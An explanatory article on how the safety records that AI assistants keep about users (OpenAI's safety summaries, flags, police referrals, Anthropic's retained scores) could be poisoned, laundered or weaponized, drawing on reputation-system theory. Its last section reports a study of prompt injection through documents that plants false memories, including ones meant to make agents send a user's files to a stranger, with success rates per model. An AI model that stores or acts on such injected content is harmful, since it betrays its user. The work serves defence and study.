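# Manipulation of the safety records that AI assistants keep about their users

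## What safety records are and how they could be manipulated

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A *stateful assistant* carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. Much of that information is mundane, such as the user's job or a dislike of long answers, but some of it concerns danger, such as a note that the user talked about suicide last week or a score from a filter that screens for threats. A *safety record* is any stored note, flag, score or enforcement history about the risk a user may pose to themselves or others.

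Companies keep safety records because danger often becomes apparent only over several conversations. For example, a user might describe wanting to hurt a neighbour one evening, then ask the next day when that neighbour usually gets home. The question is ordinary on its own, and an assistant with no record of the earlier conversation can't tell that it may be dangerous.

Once a record changes how a company treats someone, people have a reason to tamper with it. A user who means harm would want to keep their own record clean, and a person with a grudge would want to damage someone else's. Researchers have published few direct tests of either kind of tampering, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on assistants' memory and on safety filters, incidents in products already in use, and the much older history of false reports to police and online platforms.

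### Personal memory and safety records

*Personal memory* is the store of facts and preferences that an assistant uses to personalise its answers. In ChatGPT, it can draw on past chats, files, instructions that the user has written, and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Other people write most of the email in a user's Gmail inbox, so strangers can supply some of the text behind ChatGPT's stored facts about that user.

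Users have a fair amount of control over this store. They can read a summary of it, delete a saved memory, and sometimes see, below an answer, which chat or email contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out, but users can type in a correction if they find a mistake, such as ChatGPT wrongly recording that they are vegetarian.

Safety records follow different rules. Turning memory off, or choosing a temporary chat that stays out of a user's history and creates no memories, does not turn off what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, in a temporary chat ChatGPT may still use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations, and OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI does not describe in these help pages any screen where users can read or correct a safety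 note about themselves.

A decent reason to withhold such a screen is that a person planning violence could use it to check what OpenAI had noticed and then delete it. But withholding it hurts people who have a false note against them. Users can usually spot a wrong entry in personal memory because it affects the assistant's suggestions, such as the foods it recommends. With a wrong safety note, they may notice only that the assistant has become oddly guarded, and they have little chance of working out why.

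The two stores are probably less separate than OpenAI's wording suggests. A remembered fact such as "works in pest control" might well affect how an assistant interprets a question about poison, and an ordinary memory would then be serving as a safety record. This is one reason experiments on ordinary memory are relevant to safety records.

### Writing, storage, reading and action

A safety record goes through four stages. A person or program *writes* it, turning a conversation or complaint into a note, flag or score. The company *stores* it, usually under an account and for a limited period. Later, an assistant, filter or human reviewer *reads* it. Then a person or program *acts* on it. The assistant may refuse a request, the company may close the account, a parent may get a text message, or a police officer may visit someone's home.

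Most of the information missing from a safety record is lost at the writing stage, when an hour of conversation may become one sentence or one number. The most serious loss for manipulation is *provenance*, meaning information about who or what a stored item came from. Suppose a screenwriter pastes in a kidnapper's monologue and asks for help with its rhythm. A note that the user "described an abduction" would be accurate but badly misleading. Adding that the description was film dialogue the user had shared would help a later reader judge it correctly.

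The problem can get worse when the note is kept longer than the conversation, because nobody can then check one against the other. The people who finally act, such as a parent or a police officer, may see less than anyone before them because they start from whatever the company chose to pass on.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has published more than most about one such record, the *safety summary*, which is a short note on safety-relevant context from earlier conversations. OpenAI introduced these summaries on May 14, 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. They build on an aim from its earlier *Helping people when they need it most*, that a person who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another should still get an appropriate response.

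A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the conversation, withhold details or steer towards something safer. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a summary, how much earlier context might matter, and how long ChatGPT should keep considering it. OpenAI says the summaries are different from personalisation and long-term memory.

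OpenAI measured the effect in internal tests on conversations that imitate high-risk situations, counting how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within one long conversation, safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, they rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

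These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rate. If they are relative gains, a 52% improvement on the harm-to-others tests would raise a 20% success rate to about 30%, so the model would still fail most of the time. It would raise a 60% success rate to about 91%. The figures also cover the whole package of updates, including retraining, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gain came from the summaries.

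The announcement also includes scores for the summaries. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. The factuality average doesn't show how serious the errors were, which matters a great deal to anyone with a false note against them. On a scale from 1 to 5, two-thirds of the evaluations could have given a 4 and the rest a 5, in which case the errors were minor. But the average would be about the same if one in six gave a 1 and all the others gave a 5.

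OpenAI does not define "factuality", but the term most naturally means that a summary matches the conversation. A summary can meet that standard and still be false about the user. If a flatmate typed threats into someone's open account, an accurate summary of the chat would wrongly attribute the threats to the account's owner, and a test that compares summaries with chats would not detect the error.

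OpenAI reports no test against deliberate manipulation. Its evaluations simulate people whose risk becomes clear over time, and nobody in the published results tries to plant a false summary or stop the model from writing a true one. OpenAI also checked for side effects and found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring about the typical user, but it is very weak evidence about the rare user with a wrong summary, whose preferences would barely affect the average.

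The public evidence doesn't settle whether safety summaries are easy to manipulate. OpenAI may have run hostile tests without publishing the results, and the summaries' short lifetime and narrow scope limit what a false note could do.

### From a flag to the police

A *flag* is a mark by an automated system or a reviewer that a conversation or account needs attention. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company handles flags.

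Automated systems check what users write and how they behave for possible violations. The tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer review. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and may also close the person's other accounts and watch for new ones. The user can appeal.

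A smaller group of cases, those with indicators of serious real-world harm, gets a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Where OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it makes a *referral*, meaning it passes information about the user to the police. Its criteria are deliberately flexible, so a user need not have named a target, a means and a time. This makes sense because people who plan violence don't always tell a chatbot these details, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to misjudge someone who has planned nothing.

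Human review is the main protection in this scheme, and it should work well against some errors. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation will usually notice that the kidnapper's monologue belongs to a screenplay. But if an impostor typed the whole conversation, the reviewer is much less able to detect the error, because the context is false too. OpenAI doesn't explain in either post whether reviewers see the safety summaries or whether a summary can trigger a flag.

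Some alerts go to private individuals. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German edition of its September announcement of parental controls, describes alerts to parents. When automated systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cover teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity, while stating that fiction, gaming, political talk and general anger should not trigger them. OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes alarm a parent over nothing, but prefers that to staying silent. Each such case is a *false positive*, a harmless person or request marked as dangerous.

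Adults can choose a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name one adult whom OpenAI may notify about a serious self-harm concern. ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. Human reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour, and the contact receives a brief notice that gives the general reason but no transcript. The contact can't tell from the notice whether the concern is justified, but this is tolerable because the notice is only a request to check in with a friend.

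### The measures of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post that adds sanctions much milder than referral to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that someone could misuse. When a conversation suggests that a person is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end it automatically. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said the new safeguards would begin to roll out within weeks.

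Each of these measures needs some kind of record. ChatGPT can't react to recent chats unless some information about them is kept, and a pause after several endings requires a count of endings, which is effectively a safety record. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not defined "warning signs". Neither Bot Mutiny nor Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, mentions a human check before an ending or a pause.

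Smaller sanctions, such as ending a chat or pausing an account, may deserve more attention than police referrals. According to OpenAI, a police referral follows human review and then a deeper investigation. Ending a chat may involve no human judgement, and it does the user much less harm. OpenAI has released no figures for chats ended or accounts paused that would help show whether false triggers are common.

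OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or agency, no count of arrests or charges, no figure from an earlier quarter for comparison, and no total of users or conversations from which the referrals came. Nobody outside the company can estimate the false positive rate from the count alone.

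OpenAI's regular statistics leave out the police referrals that the company makes on its own initiative. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page counts 620 government requests for account data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. It also lists more than 126,000 child-safety reports. In a single quarter, OpenAI made about seven times as many police referrals on its own initiative as it received emergency requests in that half-year. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to particular measures.

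OpenAI linked two news reports as examples of referrals that did some good. One concerns cyberstalking in Florida, and the other concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Nothing in this account suggests manipulation. If the lawyer is right, however, investigators saw only one side of the conversation, and in a case where somebody had tampered with the record, the missing replies might expose the tampering.

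### What Anthropic keeps

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when the company's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, it keeps the conversation for up to two years and the chat's "trust and safety classification scores" for up to seven. The company removes ordinary chats from its storage within 30 days after users delete them.

If Anthropic deletes a chat after two years but keeps its score for seven, the score exists for five years without the words that produced it. Anyone who doubted the score in the fourth year would have nothing to check it against. Anthropic may hold some chats for longer, for instance to meet a legal duty or to combat violations. It does not explain who consults old scores, or for what purpose.

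Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* publicly describes one use of a user's history. The company may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which are more sensitive, to people who repeatedly violate its policies. It lifts them after a period with few or no violations. A more sensitive filter will wrongly flag more harmless messages, and if those flags count as violations, they will keep the user under the filter longer. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection wrongly flags some harmless content and misses some harmful content, but does not say whether wrongful flags count against the user.

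Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records that the company closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. Anthropic bans accounts for dangerous use, but also for breaches of its terms of service and for use from countries it does not support. The page does not separate these reasons, so the larger figure is not a count of dangerous people.

Some of Anthropic's other safeguards appear to work only in the moment. A classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai and brings up a banner with crisis helplines. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* says the classifier reacts to fiction about suicide as well as to possible distress, and its *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude itself. Such a broad trigger is sensible when the only consequence is a phone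 number, which does a novelist no harm, but the same signal would make a poor entry in a record kept for years.

An assistant that keeps no safety records leaves nothing to manipulate, but it can miss warning signs from earlier chats. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found this problem in Claude. Testers who had shared signs of suicidal thinking in one chat could still get detailed information about harmful substances in a new one. OpenAI's summaries should fill this gap.

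New terms for Anthropic's consumer accounts took effect on July 8, 2026, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. In *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a critic concedes that the clause on disclosure to the police is standard for the industry, but contrasts it with a separate Anthropic document on government requests, which requires a warrant or subpoena except in emergencies of imminent harm. The critic objects that the weaker text is the binding one, and that a false positive that reaches the police is more than a small inconvenience. In its report on government requests, Anthropic promises to notify affected users, except where it believes the law forbids it or in extraordinary situations such as an imminent risk of serious harm. A false record that made someone look imminently dangerous could therefore also delay Anthropic's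 notice to that person.

### Poisoning, laundering and weaponizing

*Poisoning* means causing false or misleading content to enter a stored record. For example, a brother borrows his sister's laptop and falsely tells her assistant that she can't stand coriander, and for months her recipes come without it. Poisoning a safety record works the same way, but the harm can be more serious. The false content can be a sign of danger, which hurts the person the record describes, or a reassurance, which may hurt someone the record should have protected.

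*Laundering* means removing the signs of risk or of origin from information as people or programs summarise it, move it or re-enter it. Suppose a shop claims in its newsletter that everyone loves its blue kettle. An assistant summarises the user's inbox, and a week later its stored notes read "prefers blue kettles". The shop's name has been lost, and its advertising claim is now recorded as a fact about the user. Because laundering can happen without any intent, the deliberate kind is hard to prove. A、user who manipulates the record and a careless summary can leave the same note.

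*Weaponizing* means using a safety record or a reporting channel to bring suspicion or sanctions on someone else. For example, a player who is about to lose an online word-game tournament tells the organisers that her opponent is cheating. They suspend the opponent while they investigate, and by the time they find no evidence of cheating, the final is over. The complaint worked even though the organisers reached the right verdict, because they suspended the opponent before reaching it.

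The table lists who might attempt each of these. It leaves out employees and hackers, who could alter stored records directly. In the table, *prompt injection* means text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.

| Who | What they might attempt | Stage they touch | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Poisoning with false reassurance; laundering signs of risk out of a request or a summary | Writing and reading | Possible victims of violence; the user, where the risk is self-harm |
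| Someone with access to the account | Poisoning with words the owner never typed; weaponizing the flags that follow | Writing, and through it action | The account's owner |
| The author of a document the assistant reads | Poisoning through prompt injection; laundering, if a summary drops the document's origin | Writing and reading | The user who opened the document |
| An outside complainant | Weaponizing a report to the company or the police | Action, and writing if the company files the complaint | The person named in the complaint |

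Designers have to trade off preventing users from escaping their own records against preventing other people from spoiling them. If a company makes its records quick to write and slow to fade, users will find them harder to evade, but the damage done by a malicious flatmate will also last longer. Requiring more evidence before writing anything protects guilty users as well as innocent ones.

How much a document's author could influence a user's safety record depends on how well the assistant separates what users say from what they show it. OpenAI confirms that personal memory can draw on files and email. It describes safety summaries as notes on context from earlier conversations, which may include a pasted article, a forwarded threat or a page that the user asked ChatGPT to read. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model that writes the summaries treats such material. A person who pastes in a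 threatening message to ask for advice is probably its target, but a note that doesn't record where the text came from could make them look like the sender.

It is less clear where outside complainants fit in, because the process OpenAI has published starts with its own automated detection. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* says the company also receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" to help prevent fraud, abuse and other threats. The passage does not specify what the partners send, or whether OpenAI attaches it to an individual's account. A complainant can also go straight to the police, and the assistant's records then become part of the case only if investigators ask for them.

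## What theory says about records that an adversary can influence

A flag on an account is evidence about its owner, and its strength depends on how often harmless people attract the same flag. Probability theory expresses this in a formula known as Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a user is dangerous before anyone considers the flag, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that a dangerous person gets the flag, divided by the chance that a harmless person does. A flag that is 50 times as likely for a dangerous person as for a harmless one multiplies the odds by 50.

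Users can lower the ratio by hiding their own warning signs, which reduces the first chance, and other people can lower it by planting false signs in users' records, which increases the second. The second chance is normally tiny, so even a few planted signs can multiply it several times.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a service has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are dangerous, so the prior odds that a user is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 900. Even with that high ratio, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct, because it flags 9 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones.

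Human reviewers then check the flags and uphold 90% of the true ones and 1% of the accidental ones, which leaves about 8 true cases and 10 false ones. About 45% of the upheld cases are correct, which is probably enough to justify a closer look at someone's account but not an armed raid on their home.

Suppose that people with grudges target 100 innocent users, perhaps by typing threats into accounts left open on shared computers. The detector flags 80 of the victims. Reviewers uphold half of these flags, because the attackers made the evidence to convince them. That adds 40 false cases, so only 14% of the upheld cases are now correct.

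The attack barely affects the detector's own figures. It raises the total number of flags by about 8%, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation. Nearly all the damage happens when reviewers assess the flags. The table varies only the share of planted flags that reviewers uphold.

| Planted flags upheld | Extra false cases | Upheld cases that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 | 43% |
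| 10% | 8 | 31% |
| 50% | 40 | 14% |
| 90% | 72 | 9% |

The attack would hardly matter if reviewers rejected planted flags as reliably as accidental ones, but a company can't assume that they will. Reviewers can usually tell from the surrounding conversation that a flagged passage belongs to a screenplay, but they may not be able to tell that an impostor wrote it. A company that tests its reviewers only on accidental flags will therefore learn very little about how they handle planted ones.

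If the dangerous users instead learned to hide well enough to halve the detector's catch rate, and nobody planted anything, about 29% of upheld cases would be correct. The more serious harm is that the detector would miss five or six dangerous people instead of one, which that percentage doesn't show.

The example doesn't show how common planting is. Companies publish no count of attempts against AI accounts, and rates of false reports to police or online platforms are only a rough guide.

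The likelihood ratios of repeated flags can be multiplied only if each flag adds new information. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 900, would together multiply the odds by 810,000. In the example, that would make a twice-flagged user about 89% likely to be dangerous, even before any human review. But repeated flags may share a cause. A flatmate who typed a threat on Monday can type another on Tuesday, and a novelist may set off the detector with every chapter. Anyone who treats such flags as independent will count the same evidence more than once and become too confident that the user is dangerous.

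### Slander, self-promotion and whitewashing

Computer scientists studied similar problems in *reputation systems* long before chatbots. These systems turn feedback about past behaviour into a score that helps strangers decide whom to trust, as eBay does for buyers and sellers. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes three attacks that matter here. *Slander* is false negative feedback about someone else. *Self-promotion* is falsely raising one's own reputation. *Whitewashing* is escaping the consequences of bad behaviour by repairing a damaged reputation, often by returning under a new name.

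An assistant's safety record differs from an eBay reputation because a model writes it from one account's conversations, while eBay users rate each other. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a single slanderer usually has little effect on a reputation system, so slander mainly involves groups. A safety summary has no honest ratings from other people to offset a lie, so one person with ten minutes at somebody else's keyboard might be able to corrupt it. But that person has to get false words into a conversation that the model will summarise, which is much harder than leaving a bad review.

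Self-promotion works only where a system gives credit for good signs, so a safety record that contained only warning signs would be immune to it. Such a record would also be quite unfair, because if a user writes crime novels, a note about their violent material ought to say so. But if the model accepts such explanations, a user who means harm can invent one. Designers can't fairly leave this context out, so they can only try to distinguish what the user has claimed from what other evidence supports.

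Whitewashing applies most directly to safety records. Hoffman and colleagues point out that systems based only on negative feedback are especially vulnerable to it, because a newcomer has the same score as someone who has behaved well for years. Safety records seem to be mostly of this kind. A new account has no flags, and neither does one with years of harmless chats.

### The cost of cheap new accounts

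*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how much a community loses when its members can easily change names. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but players can freely take a new name at any time. In each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

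With permanent names, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This no longer works if players can change names freely, because a cheater can return in the next round looking like a newcomer. In theory, the players could all threaten to stop cooperating forever if anybody cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a good history of their own. Anyone who takes a new name can then be cheated again, which gives people a reason to look after the name they have. Genuine newcomers are cheated too, though they have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff drops from 1 point per round to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that,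 in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do much better.

The 0.95 doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because it depends on the payoffs and the random pairing. The companies also enforce rules centrally, while the players in the model have to punish each other. But the main argument doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. If a company treats a new account as well as an old one with a clean record, a banned user loses only their saved history and the time it takes to open a second account. To make a ban a harsher penalty, the company has to treat newcomers worse, charge for accounts or find out which accounts belong to the same person.

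Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can also shut out poor people who would have behaved well. They prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*, where a trusted intermediary certifies one identifier per person for each community, using encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss make the related argument that bans usually fail because accounts are disposable, rather than because users are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online identity. It is hard to imagine this working at the scale of ChatGPT.

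Permanent identifiers would also make slander worse. At present, an innocent person whose record somebody has poisoned can escape it by opening a new account. This is called whitewashing, and offenders do it too, so a company that prevents them from doing it also prevents victims. The more closely accounts are tied to people, the more an innocent user depends on being able to correct the record.

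### Sybil attacks and the impossibility theorem

Someone with many accounts can also use them all at once. In a *Sybil attack*, one participant poses as several. Computer networks often guard against a dishonest participant by giving several participants the same job, but this fails if one participant is posing as all of them.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that without a central authority, one attacker can always pose as many participants in a network, except under unrealistic assumptions. The paper proves that even if the network makes everyone solve a difficult puzzle at the same moment, to stop one computer from posing as several, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten. If the network checks participants one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of identities. Letting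 accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because enough fakes can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

This proof doesn't apply directly to AI companies, because they are central authorities over their own accounts. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that a central authority has to ensure each person has exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. It also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities. A company that asks new users only for an email address does neither.

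Sybil attacks threaten safety records mainly through outside complaints. If one person files twenty complaints from twenty accounts, they seem to come from twenty witnesses, and a company that multiplies their likelihood ratios will be badly misled. Extra accounts give an attacker no direct way to alter a summary that a model writes from the victim's own chats.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) contains the best-known impossibility theorem in this area. In networks where members report how much they trust each other and a formula turns the reports into scores, no symmetric formula can be Sybil-proof. Traupman explains that a formula is *symmetric* if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged, so the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on members' identities.

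The theorem holds because an attacker can build a replica of the entire network out of fake accounts. A symmetric formula can't distinguish the replica from the original, so it must give the fake version of the most trusted member the same score as the real one. In practice an attacker may need far less effort. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if attackers can add only one fake account.

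Some formulas avoid the theorem by scoring everyone from one member's point of view. One, called max-flow, treats trust like water running through pipes from that member to everybody else. The fakes are downstream of the attacker and can receive only the trust that real members have let through, so none of them can score higher than the attacker could alone. However, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that an attacker can still profit under max-flow from the combined scores of many fakes, even when each score is modest.

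Cheng and Friedman's theorem is about attackers who raise their own standing in a network of mutual ratings. It does not prove that safety records are bound to fail, because a summary of one user's conversations involves no such network and the theorem does not cover slander. It would become relevant if a company weighted complaints by the complainants' reputations and calculated those reputations from users' reports about each other.

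There are also positive results, such as the reputation system proposed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), which has a strong guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions. Christiano also observes that many existing systems are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes and side information that helps to identify malicious users. AI companies can keep their algorithms secret and have plenty of side information, such as login histories, but the stakes are no longer low once they start to refer people to the police.

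### Thresholds, expiry and outside reports

A company worried about false flags might demand stronger evidence. Suppose a stricter detector in the invented example catches 70% of dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest. If nobody plants anything, the share of upheld cases that are correct rises from 45% to 86%. But if the 80 planted flags still get through, the share is 13%, slightly lower than with the original detector and the same planted flags. The stricter detector also misses two more dangerous users.

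The stricter threshold fails because people who invent evidence can often make it as strong as they need to. Someone who types threats into a flatmate's account is trying to reach the threshold, unlike a novelist who sets off the detector by accident. Raising the threshold would help more if the company also required evidence that is hard to fake, such as signs that the owner was the person typing.

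Hoffman and colleagues describe the same dilemma in reputation systems, where a weak reaction to negative feedback limits slander but lets bad behaviour go on for longer, and a strong reaction does the opposite. A company can reduce the problem by using mild measures on weak evidence and saving severe ones for strong evidence, but only if the mild measures stay mild. OpenAI's plan to pause accounts after repeated chat endings would let several weak judgements add up to a stronger sanction, and one persistent impostor could have caused all of them.

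Letting notes expire involves a similar choice, since true notes expire along with false ones. But short lifetimes help innocent people, because someone who borrowed a laptop once may never get another chance to plant a threat, while a person who is planning violence will often keep showing new warning signs. This is much less reassuring if the impostor lives with the victim, or if the dangerous user is patient enough to say nothing for a month.

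Weighing old behaviour against new is also difficult. If a long good history counts for a lot, a user can build one up and then exploit it, and the system will be slow to detect the change. Some reputation systems therefore give extra weight to recent bad behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues warn that this extra weight lets attackers drive out honest members if the system has no protection against false reports. An assistant might compromise by reacting quickly to a new warning sign but letting its effect fade unless other evidence supports it.

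Outside reports are harder still to handle. Some reputation systems ignore them and use only direct experience, which limits the power of groups that lie together. An AI company that did the same, relying on conversations and ignoring complaints, would also ignore a sister who has seen her brother buying weapons and knows that he never mentions them to ChatGPT. A conversation also isn't fully direct evidence about the account's owner, since somebody else may have typed it.

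A list of trusted reporters helps against Sybil attacks, since an attacker can't join it just by opening more accounts. But it also concentrates the risk, and Hoffman and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over a member whom the system trusts in advance can do considerable damage before anyone finds out. They suggest audits and limits on how far the system trusts even these members. The same advice would apply to the "trusted security and safety partners" from which OpenAI receives information.

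Economists have also designed rewards for honest reports. Loiseau gives the example of a weather forecaster who earns more points the closer the forecast is to what happens. Under one such rule, forecasters can expect the most points when they announce what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of sun is 70% can expect 0.79 points for announcing 70%, but only 0.70 for announcing 100%. The rule works only when the outcome is known, and for danger reports it seldom is. If the police visit a man and he never attacks anybody, it may be impossible to tell whether they prevented an attack or the complaint was false.

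When the outcome is unknown, a system can reward people for reports that help to predict what others report. Honest reporting is then stable, because nobody gains by lying while the others are truthful. But according to Loiseau, it's also stable for everybody to give the same answer regardless of the facts. Such rewards probably wouldn't deter someone with a grudge, since getting the victim into trouble may be worth far more to them than the reward.

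*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to limit what a Sybil attacker can gain rather than to make the attack impossible. An AI company could similarly cap how much any single source can change a record, and count linked accounts as one source. It could also treat a complaint as a reason to look at the account, but add nothing to the record until it finds independent evidence. A false complaint would then take up some reviewers' time but do much less harm to the innocent user, unless the complainant had also tampered with the conversations the reviewers read.

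## Experiments that plant false memories in assistants

The damage from planted evidence depends on how easily someone can plant it. Researchers have measured how easy this is for personal memory and for the memory of *agents*, assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as email, calendars and web browsers. These experiments attack ordinary memory, so their results apply to safety records only to the extent that companies write and read the two in similar ways.

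In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly weak attacker who controls only one document and can't see the user's stored memories, the assistant's hidden instructions or any later conversation. The attacker adds a passage meant to make the assistant store a false statement about the user. The user then opens the document and asks an ordinary question about it. If the assistant stores the false statement, it stays unused until a later conversation makes it relevant.

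### The write and read equations

Pulipaka and colleagues describe memory with two equations. This one covers the conversation in which the false memory gets in:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of memories already stored, and U is everything the assistant receives from the user, meaning the question and any attached document. W is the writer, which decides what to save, and M′ is the enlarged set. The other equation covers a later conversation:

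y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new request. R picks out stored memories that seem relevant, and G, the model, uses them to produce the answer y.

In the write equation, U includes both the user's question and the stranger's document, and a writer that can't tell them apart may save the stranger's claim as a fact about the user. The equation also only adds memories, so a record that expires, like OpenAI's safety summaries, would need a further step to remove old memories.

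An attack has to succeed at three stages, and the paper measures each. The *injection rate* is the share of poisoned documents that lead the assistant to save a memory with the attacker's intended meaning. The *retrieval rate* is the share of stored false memories that the system retrieves in a later conversation. The *usage rate* is the share of later conversations with a false memory in the model's context in which that memory influences the model's answer or action. Another model judged whether attacks had succeeded, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

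### How often assistants stored the false memories

The tests used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was a "behaviour" goal, such as an invented preference, opinion or personal fact. In the other 200, it was an "agent action" goal, meant to make an agent do something harmful later, such as sending the user's files to a stranger.

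The researchers tried the attack on six leading models of spring 2026, with two ways of managing memory. Either the model decides what to save, or a separate manager reads the exchange afterwards and decides. The table gives the injection rates for the main attack, with no added defences.

| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Behaviour, separate manager | Agent action, model saves | Agent action, separate manager |
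|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best and often told the user about the hidden request. In the behaviour tests where models managed their own memory, Claude openly refused in 42% of the cases in which it saved nothing. The other models usually ignored the request silently, so their users got no warning of the attempt.

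These rates depend heavily on the attack. An older attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time in the same behaviour tests. In a smaller experiment on GPT-5.4, success rates for twenty wordings of the attack ranged from 0% to 100%. An ordinary document is therefore unlikely to poison a memory this way by accident, but an attacker who finds an effective wording can reuse it in any number of documents.

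Success rates depend just as heavily on the software around the model. Each company has its own way of showing documents to its model, telling it what to remember and letting it save memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in an imitation of ChatGPT's setup, the attack succeeded in 97% of 100 cases. In an imitation of Claude's setup, it succeeded against the same model in only 3%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 36% of cases in the imitation of Claude's setup and 77% in the imitation of ChatGPT's. This is a strong reason not to apply the table's percentages to safety summaries, since a model that writes them presumably has quite different instructions and tools.

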